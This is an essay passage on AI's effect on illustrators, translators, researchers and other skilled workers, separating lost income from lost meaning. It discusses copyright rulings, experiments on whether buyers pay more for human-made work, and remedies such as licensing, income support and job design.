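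Kim and colleagues trace the effect to the beliefs that passionate workers would have volunteered for the task anyway and that they find the work rewarding in itself. The effect was strongest among people who believe the world is basically just, as one would expect if they wanted a reason to think the worker had not lost out. These experiments show what people consider acceptable, not how often employers act on it.

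Northeastern Global News' *The downside of managers relying too heavily on 'intrinsically motivated' workers* (2026) reports on a later series of studies by Sangah Bae and a co-author, with more than 4,300 participants. When managers with two employees assigned extra tasks such as filing paperwork, about 55% gave them to the employee they thought enjoyed the job more, just above the 50% expected by chance.

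The preference was much clearer in a laboratory experiment where the extra task could cost an employee a bonus. In each group of three, two employees competed for $5 by entering data for eight minutes, and a manager had to interrupt one of them with another task. 74% of managers chose the more motivated employee, and only about 30% of the motivated employees won the bonus. The exact percentage of managers is uncertain because the 100 participants included only about 33 of them, but the experiment shows how enjoying work can cost someone money even when nobody intends it. Managers also expected extra work to lower job satisfaction by only 0.2 points, while motivated employees reported a drop of one point.

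The belief that passion can replace pay is mostly mistaken, since enjoying a drawing doesn't pay the rent. But people can choose to give up some income for work they love, and AI can undo that bargain. Suppose the illustrator accepts $20,000 from a publisher that would have to pay $25,000 for duller work. If the publisher then gives the drawing to software and has her correct the results, she has lost the reason she accepted $5,000 less. An employer who keeps praising her passion makes that loss harder to notice. *The Passion Paradigm*, a dissertation about professionals, argues that the ideology of passion serves employers by making people experience problems at work as personal ones.

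### Is meaningful paid work a recent idea?

The connection between paid work and meaning may feel permanent because it is older than anyone alive. Susskind points out that ancient philosophers saw it differently. Plato wanted to deny artisans a part in political life. Aristotle called the life of artisans and tradesmen "ignoble and inimical to excellence", and cited a law in Thebes that barred people from office until they had stayed out of trade for ten years.

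Clara Collier writes in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* that before industrialization people had little sense that work could be dignified or meaningful in itself. She traces the modern work ethic to eighteenth-century England and says it became much stronger in nineteenth-century America. Work had become central by the late 1930s, when the US government paid writers to record the life stories of thousands of older Americans. A 2025 analysis found that work featured in those stories as prominently as family and community.

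The history is better evidence of public esteem than of workers' own feelings. Plato and Aristotle were not craftsmen, and a potter in Athens could have been proud of a good jar whatever they thought of him. Before industrialization, many people also farmed or made things for their own household, so the work they found meaningful was not necessarily paid.

Even today, the connection between work and meaning varies. Susskind cites a survey of 17 advanced economies in which 25% of adults mentioned their occupation or career when asked what gives their life meaning. That is a lot of people, but still a minority.

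Collier thinks people can live without meaningful work but not without some way of earning respect. A job lets them earn it through what they do instead of whom they know. She describes a 1984 study of upper-class women in a Midwestern city who didn't need to earn money and spent much of their time raising funds for operas and hospitals. Few seemed to care much about results, and one said, "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying." If Collier is right, people who lose paid work may find other sources of standing, but these could depend more on family and class. The history shows that the connection between income and meaning can change, but not that a displaced 50-year-old is wrong to feel it or that what replaces it will be better.

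### What have economists said?

Susskind accuses economists of two opposite errors. Their standard models leave meaning out, and he cites a 2020 review that found only two economics papers calling for it to be included. But in public, leading economists say that jobs matter for much more than income. David Autor has said that work "gives people's lives structure and meaning", and Daron Acemoglu has written that people get "purpose and meaning in life" from good jobs, not from redistribution.

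Autor's statement can be true even if people also find meaning elsewhere. Acemoglu's implies that people need a job to find meaning, which Susskind considers an exaggeration because many find it in caring for relatives, volunteering or hobbies. An economist who relies on the standard model counts only the lost wage. One who thinks meaning requires a good job will assume that anyone who loses the job has lost the meaning too, and has little reason to check. Both errors make it easy to overlook that losing meaning is separate from losing income.

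To avoid treating the two losses as one, Susskind separates an "economic problem", how to give people an income if there isn't enough work, from a "meaning problem", how they would find purpose without it. A basic income and a guaranteed job both address the economic problem. People who favor a guaranteed job often assume that unpaid activities are a poor source of meaning, and Susskind wants them to defend that assumption openly. Acemoglu could reply that the assumption is accurate in societies where people still judge one another by their jobs. Susskind's complaint that meaning is neglected is less true than it was in 2023, since Joshua Gans and others have now included meaning in their models.

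### Can separating the losses hide one of them?

Some people will suspect that the distinction is a polite way to dismiss ruined livelihoods, because separating the illustrator's drawing from her income makes it easy to tell her that she still has what really matters. People with a secure salary also find the distinction easiest to make. Someone who has to choose between buying paint and paying for electricity suffers both losses at once, and a philosopher's example of a contented amateur is little help to them.

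Talk of meaning can also shift attention to the loss that is cheaper for employers to address. Wolfe advises executives to let employees say what they fear losing, and suggests mentoring for people who grieve over lost mastery. A company could do both and still dismiss the same people on the same terms. If 30 illustrators each lost $20,000 a year, listening to them would not replace any of the $600,000 they lost in total each year. Wolfe recognizes this danger and insists that listening doesn't "absolve employers of responsibility", because employers still owe workers practical support and a voice in decisions.

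The complaint is right about how people can misuse the distinction, but treating the two losses as one does not prevent that misuse. The participants who thought it was fair for a passionate artist to clean the bathroom were merging pay and meaning, because they counted the artist's love of the work as part of the payment. An illustrator who keeps the two separate can answer that the publisher cannot count her enjoyment of drawing as pay and still owes her the money.

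## How does the argument change when the question is who can charge?

Arguments about AI and skilled work are often about what counts as art, what counts as theft or what makes a life respectable. Many are easier to judge as claims about who can still charge for their work once a machine makes something similar for $5. A complaint is about income if replacing the lost money would settle it, and otherwise it is probably at least partly about meaning.

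### What lets people charge for work a machine can imitate?

Without special protection, the illustrator could charge no more than $25 for her picture of a fox once the publisher could get one from a machine for $5. Laws, contracts and reputation can raise that limit, either by making the machine's picture more expensive or by adding something to hers that a machine can't supply.

Copyright could make machine pictures more expensive if AI companies had to pay for the work they train on. As of early November, American courts had not settled whether they must, Williams reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The dispute is about fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Two federal judges in California ruled on it in June 2025, and both limited their rulings to the facts before them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings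 to Case Records* (2026).

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training a model on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books before legal fees. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence that its model harmed the market for their books.

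The two judges disagreed about the harm that matters most to the illustrator. The judge in *Kadrey* thought a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if it never reproduced their sentences. The judge in *Bartz* compared that complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Copyright might protect some creators from machine competition if other courts follow *Kadrey*, but it will protect them only from copying if they follow *Bartz*.

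On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had built a legal search tool with material derived from Westlaw's summaries of points of law. It was the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) thinks the reasoning threatens companies that make generative AI, though he writes for a group that represents copyright owners. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes.

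American law is clearer about what machines produce. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), an appeals court held that only a human can be the author of a copyrighted work, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026. The Copyright Office says that writing a prompt usually doesn't make someone an author, though copyright can cover what a person adds or rearranges. The illustrator can therefore sell a right that doesn't come with a purely machine-made picture. Suppose the publisher also plans to make fox toys and would pay $200 for the right to stop rivals from copying the picture. She could then charge up to $225, though a designer who reworks the machine's fox enough to own the changes might charge less.

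Unions can use contracts to reserve work for people. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) mentions the Writers Guild of America West, whose contract terms for film and television writers require companies to disclose AI material and limit their power to make writers use AI. Such terms bind only the companies that sign them. Self-employed illustrators in the United States generally can't bargain this way, because antitrust law treats independent sellers who agree on prices as a cartel. Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument also implies that employers will have more reason to automate work if a union wins pay well above what its members could earn elsewhere.

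Lawyers, doctors and engineers can also charge for taking responsibility. The rules of many professions require a licensed person to answer for the work even when AI does most of it. These rules prevent AI from offering the service alone, but license holders still compete with one another. Suppose a sworn translator charges $100 to translate and certify a set of divorce papers, which takes her two hours. With an AI draft, she needs 30 minutes. If there are plenty of sworn translators, competition will push the fee toward $25, even though AI can't sign the certificate. She would then need four times as many clients to earn the same, and a lower translation fee is unlikely to increase the number of divorces that much.

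Well-known artists are harder to undercut. Dean (2023), in *AI is not the real enemy of artists*, observes that collectors often pay as much for the artist's name as for the picture itself. But most illustrators aren't well known, and copyright protects particular pictures, not styles, so anyone can ask an image generator for a fox in a famous artist's style. *Generative AI and Artists* (2024) considers paying artists when people use their names in prompts. That could work only if people used the names often and would pay more for the resulting images, and if the companies involved had a reason to share the money. An illustrator known only to 30 editors would probably earn nothing from this.

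### Will buyers pay more because a person made it?

The human-made premium is the extra amount buyers pay for something because a person made it. In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they were willing to pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work, but they did not have to spend any money to say so.

In many experiments, people see the same work with different labels. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which people who believed AI had made a painting liked it less and found it less beautiful and profound. But people who rate a work lower may still be willing to pay as much for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story and told some of them AI had written it. Those people rated the story lower, but spent just as long reading it and were willing to pay just as much to finish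 it.

The most thorough test with real money found no premium. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) created a small market for computer games with 1,025 participants. Designers started from a plain game resembling *Tetris* or *Pong* and improved it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. They competed against an AI system that sent the same agent one message and never tested the result. Buyers could pay up to $1 to play the improved game for at least a minute instead of the plain one.

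In the first study, buyers offered 47 cents on average for games designed by AI alone and 37 cents for games designed by people. Buyers also valued the AI's games more than those designed by professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators, though the gap was smaller. Across the studies, buyers valued the AI's games 6.8 cents more than people's games when they didn't know who had designed each game, and 6.0 cents more when they did. Knowing that a person had designed a game was therefore worth about 0.8 cents, too little to distinguish from zero. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't make them value the human's games more either.

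These games are a poor guide to hand-drawn pictures, though, because an AI agent wrote the code for the human-designed games too. McGurk and Khachaturov cite auction experiments by Mandel and Imas in which people valued art much less if AI was even slightly involved. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people also valued art less when AI had only assisted a human artist. Buyers may therefore have seen all the games as AI products. The result from the games is strong evidence against a premium for telling a machine what to make, but weaker evidence about work a person makes by hand.

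The economist Alex Imas described an experiment with art prints to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When only one print existed, people paid much more for it if they thought a person had made it than if they thought AI had. When there were 500 copies, they paid much less for the human-made print, but the price of the AI print didn't change. Imas thinks buyers no longer felt a connection with the artist when there were so many copies.

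That is discouraging for an illustrator whose pictures appear in thousands of copies of a book. If the book has 20 pictures and a print run of 5,000, the publisher could pay her $500 a picture instead of $5 by charging each buyer about $2 more, which many parents might pay. On a run of 500 copies, each buyer would have to pay nearly $20 more.

Buyers also have to believe the label. In the game market, people who didn't know who had designed a game couldn't tell the AI's games from human ones. They put the chance of a human designer at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the human ones. Suppose parents would pay $2 more for hand-drawn pictures, but half the books sold as hand-drawn are not. A parent who knows this should offer only about $1 more, which brings in $5,000 on 5,000 copies, or $250 a picture. The illustrator could earn $400 at the library in the time a drawing takes, so she stops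 drawing for publishers, while the fakes stay on sale and parents have even less reason to trust the label.

For this reason, McGurk and Khachaturov want governments to treat proof of human work as protection for workers rather than as a luxury label. They think the proof should be easy to move between platforms, open to audit and respectful of privacy. One existing attempt is Cara, a portfolio website for artists that bans AI-generated submissions. They see it as early evidence that a separate market for human work is forming, but not as evidence that artists can charge more there yet.

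### What could people still sell?

In *What will remain for people to do*, Susskind imagines machines that do every economically useful task better than people. He thinks three limits on automation would still leave some paid work, but finds a weakness in each.

Susskind's "general equilibrium limits" come from comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can translate 10 pages an hour or make 100 drawings, while a person can translate half a page or make one drawing. The machine is better at both, but it could make 10 drawings in the time it takes to translate a page, while the person could make only two, so it makes sense for the person to translate. Susskind warns that such work may not pay enough to live on. If the machine costs $1 an hour to run, it translates a page for 10 cents, so a person who translates half a page an hour can earn only 5 cents an hour.

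Preference limits exist where buyers want a person to do the work. Spectators enjoy seeing how well a human being can play chess, and a dying patient may want company from someone who can feel for them. But few people would insist on a human being no matter what they had to give up. Someone who prefers a human doctor to an equally accurate machine might choose the machine if it missed half as many cancers. Tastes could also change until people prefer machine-made work.

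Moral limits apply where people believe a human being ought to make a decision, such as sentencing a criminal. How strong these limits are depends on people's reasons for them. If people want human judges because they explain their decisions better, a machine that gives better explanations removes the objection. If they think a defendant has a right to be judged by another human being, the objection remains however good machines become, though Susskind expects better machines to test people's conviction.

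For the illustrator, the preference limit matters most, and Imas is more optimistic about it than Susskind. In *Someday we will all be artists*, Imas argues that people who love a song or a picture want to know about the person behind it. He expects people to spend more on goods and services whose value depends partly on who provides them as AI makes other things cheap. He calls these the relational sector. One of his examples, in MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026), is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided it had gone too far, and began hiring more baristas per store.

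Imas's historical precedent is photography. After cameras arrived in 1839, many portrait painters lost their livelihoods, but painting itself flourished as artists turned to things a camera couldn't do. This supports his view that the art will survive, but it is less reassuring for the artists. The later success of Impressionism did not help a portrait painter who had no clients in 1850 earn a living. One of Imas's readers objects that photography took over only the copying of appearances, while AI takes over drafting, style and technical fluency. The reader expects more people to make art and fewer to win lasting recognition for it.

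The economist Phil Trammell doubts that the relational sector can keep the labor share high in the long run. The labor share is the part of an economy's income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of machines, land and companies. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he accepts that even a mild taste for human performers could keep that share high if everything else became plentiful enough. But he expects machines to keep producing new things for people to buy. A Mongolian economist centuries ago might have predicted that people with enough horses and yogurt would spend the rest of their income on singers, but people found other things to buy. Pay in American arts, entertainment and recreation is still less than 0.6% of GDP. Trammell takes no position on whether wages would rise, and workers could earn more than today while receiving a smaller share of total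 income.

Imas replies that performers are the wrong comparison. A doctor might hand over the paperwork and even the diagnosis to a machine, and patients might still pay extra for a person to break the news and support them. Economists would then count medicine as part of the relational sector. Imas admits economists don't yet have the data to say how many jobs are like this, so his disagreement with Trammell is unresolved.

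Collier objects that a relational economy could provide an income and still be a bad place to earn it. If customers pay for the person, success depends more on connections and less on achievement. She describes an Italian American neighborhood in 1950s Boston where people cared more about loyalty to the group than about jobs, and where other boys might bully a boy who did too well at school. McGurk and Khachaturov similarly worry that workers will have to sell their personality. An illustrator who loves solving visual problems might keep her $20,000 by filming herself at her desk and chatting with fans, but she would lose part of what she liked about the work.

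### What do researchers charge for?

Most researchers don't charge for each result. A mathematician can't own a theorem, because copyright covers the wording of a paper but not the ideas in it. Journals rarely pay for papers, and some charge to publish them. Universities pay mathematicians a salary, and hire and promote them based partly on credit for their earlier results.

AI can change who earns a living from research before it changes any prices. Suppose a university has one job at $100,000 and 200 applicants. It used to consider only people with six good papers, because few had that many. If AI helps most applicants write six, the university might choose by recommendation letters instead. The job would still pay $100,000, but someone else may get it.

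This helps explain why mathematicians reacted differently to the proofs of 2026. Scott Aaronson could stop feeling that he was needed to prove theorems and still keep his salary, but students at Berkeley also had to worry about their income. Employed programmers are in a similar position to researchers, since their employer pays them a salary and usually owns the code. A cheap substitute threatens their next job or promotion before their current pay.

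### Five familiar arguments

"Nobody is stopping you from drawing" means that people can still draw even if they can no longer charge for it. That is true, and a fair reply to an amateur who thinks image generators have made drawing pointless. But people usually say it to professionals who complain about lost income, and it doesn't address their complaint. It also leaves out the wages people give up when they spend time on unpaid practice.

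The claim that AI output is not art is a reason to keep paying artists only if buyers care about the difference. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang doesn't think AI can make art, as he explains in Michigan Public's *Writer Ted Chiang on AI and grappling with big ideas* (2024). Newport, in *Brandon Sanderson vs. AI Art*, calls art a way for one person to communicate a state of mind to another. A publisher that needs a picture of a fox could agree with both and still use an image generator, because the picture doesn't have to be art.

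The argument works better for meaning than for income. Newport describes a talk in which the novelist Brandon Sanderson said he would object to AI art even if it used fewer resources and no copyrighted work. Sanderson's early manuscripts failed to sell, but finishing them gave him satisfaction and taught him to write. That is a good reason to keep writing novels, but it doesn't help a ghostwriter whose clients have left. Sanderson also urges people to refuse machine-made manuscripts. If enough readers did, writers could keep charging, but buyers in the game market showed no sign of refusing.

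"Training is theft" means that creators should be able to charge AI companies for using their work, or to refuse. The claim is directly about income, but the payments would probably be too small to replace the income from a career. If the illustrator has made 400 drawings, she would need $50 a year for each one to earn $20,000 a year from licensing. At that rate, a company that trained on two billion pictures would owe $100 billion a year. And a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright pictures could still produce the $5 fox. Some artists care more about consent than money, and a settlement that pays them without first asking permission doesn't address their objection.

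People who say "AI opens creation to everyone" mean that nobody has to pay a professional, or train for years, to get something made. There is good evidence that newcomers benefit. In the first game study, 87.5% of the designers enjoyed the work at least moderately, and 80.7% were at least moderately proud of their game. But an illustrator who has lost clients already knows that those clients can now make their own pictures. And when everyone had the same coding agent, buyers rated professionals' games only 0.13 standard deviations above amateurs', which leaves professionals little extra skill to charge for.

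"Work gives dignity" means that people feel respected only if others pay for what they do. People often use this claim against a basic income, and it is a real objection to the idea that money is enough. Collier quotes a Las Vegas bartender who lost work during the pandemic and did not want "free money for no work". But jobs can take dignity away too. Workers whom Studs Terkel interviewed in 1970s Chicago, from farm laborers to advertising executives, complained that employers treated them like robots. Hearing that work gives dignity doesn't get an unemployed illustrator a job or an income, and it may make her feel worse by repeating a norm she has failed to meet.

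### Are fears about AI really fears about capitalism?

Chiang has done much to popularize this view. On The Ezra Klein Show in 2021, Klein asked him why people worry that superintelligent AI will kill everyone. Chiang answered that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He thought people would fear new technology much less if the whole world were like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. He reasoned that people are put out of work because companies want to cut costs, not because of anything inherent in the technology.

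This is a poor answer to Klein's question, since living in Denmark would not protect anyone from an AI system that killed everyone. It is a much better point about jobs, and it offers a way to tell the two losses apart. A fear that would disappear in Chiang's Denmark is mainly about income. The illustrator would no longer worry about rent there, but Lee Sedol would still have lost to AlphaGo and would still have had his reasons for retiring.

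"Capitalism" may also be too broad a name for the cause. A state-owned publisher with a fixed budget would have the same reason to choose a $5 picture over a $500 one. In Chiang's Denmark, the illustrator would still face cheap substitutes, but she could afford to lose her clients.

Klein returned to the remark in the New York Times piece *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About*, and Dean made a similar argument about artists. Dean thinks the market had already damaged art by making professionals work to other people's instructions and persuading amateurs that unsold art doesn't count. He would use the wealth from AI to fund a basic income, shorter working hours or public support for the arts, so that artists could make what they wanted. This should appeal to artists who dislike commissions, but it would do less for an illustrator who enjoys solving an editor's problem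 and seeing the finished book.

Chiang's own views go beyond money. If AI can't make art, then it can't make art in Denmark either.

### What does the question of charging leave out?

When software became able to replace the hospital translator, he could still charge as much as before, but his attributable contribution fell. Asking only who can charge would miss that loss. There is some evidence of a similar effect among the game designers. After they watched the AI design a game by itself, they made better games, but their pride in them fell by 0.14 standard deviations. Their enjoyment didn't clearly change. The drop in pride was barely statistically significant, so it needs confirming.

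People can also lose an audience they never charged. Suppose the illustrator posts her evening drawings online for 2,000 followers, each of whom looks at 50 of the 500 pictures in their feed each day. About 200 of them see a given drawing. If machine-made images increase the feed to 5,000 pictures and her followers still look at 50, only about 20 will see it. Trammell makes the related point that even free entertainment takes time. A basic income would let her draw more, but it wouldn't restore her audience.

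Many activities never had a price. Dean thinks AI is little threat to amateurs because most of them don't try to earn money from art. The volunteers who decompiled video games weren't trying to earn money either, but AI disrupted their community. A father who makes up bedtime stories might be hurt when his daughter asks for the chatbot's stories instead. Copyright and union contracts can't help him, because he doesn't sell his stories.

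### Which remedy fits which loss?

Licensing payments would make AI companies pay for the work they use. Income support includes a guaranteed income and grants like Ireland's. Job design means deciding which tasks to give to machines. For example, a publisher might automate an illustrator's invoices and leave the drawing to her. Protected practice means keeping some settings where people agree not to use machines, as in chess tournaments.

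| Remedy | Lost income | Loss of meaning | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing payments | Replace some of it, mainly for people with a large or well-known body of work | Help a little if artists value the acknowledgement or the right to refuse | Beginners with nothing to license |
| Income support | Replaces it if the payments are large enough | Gives people time to practice, but doesn't bring back clients or the sense of being needed | The hospital translator, who is still on full pay |
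| Job design | Helps only people who still have a job | Can preserve the tasks people care about | Freelancers whose clients have left |
| Protected practice | Replaces little of it, except where audiences or governments pay | Works well for people who value competition or skill | People who wanted to produce something others need |
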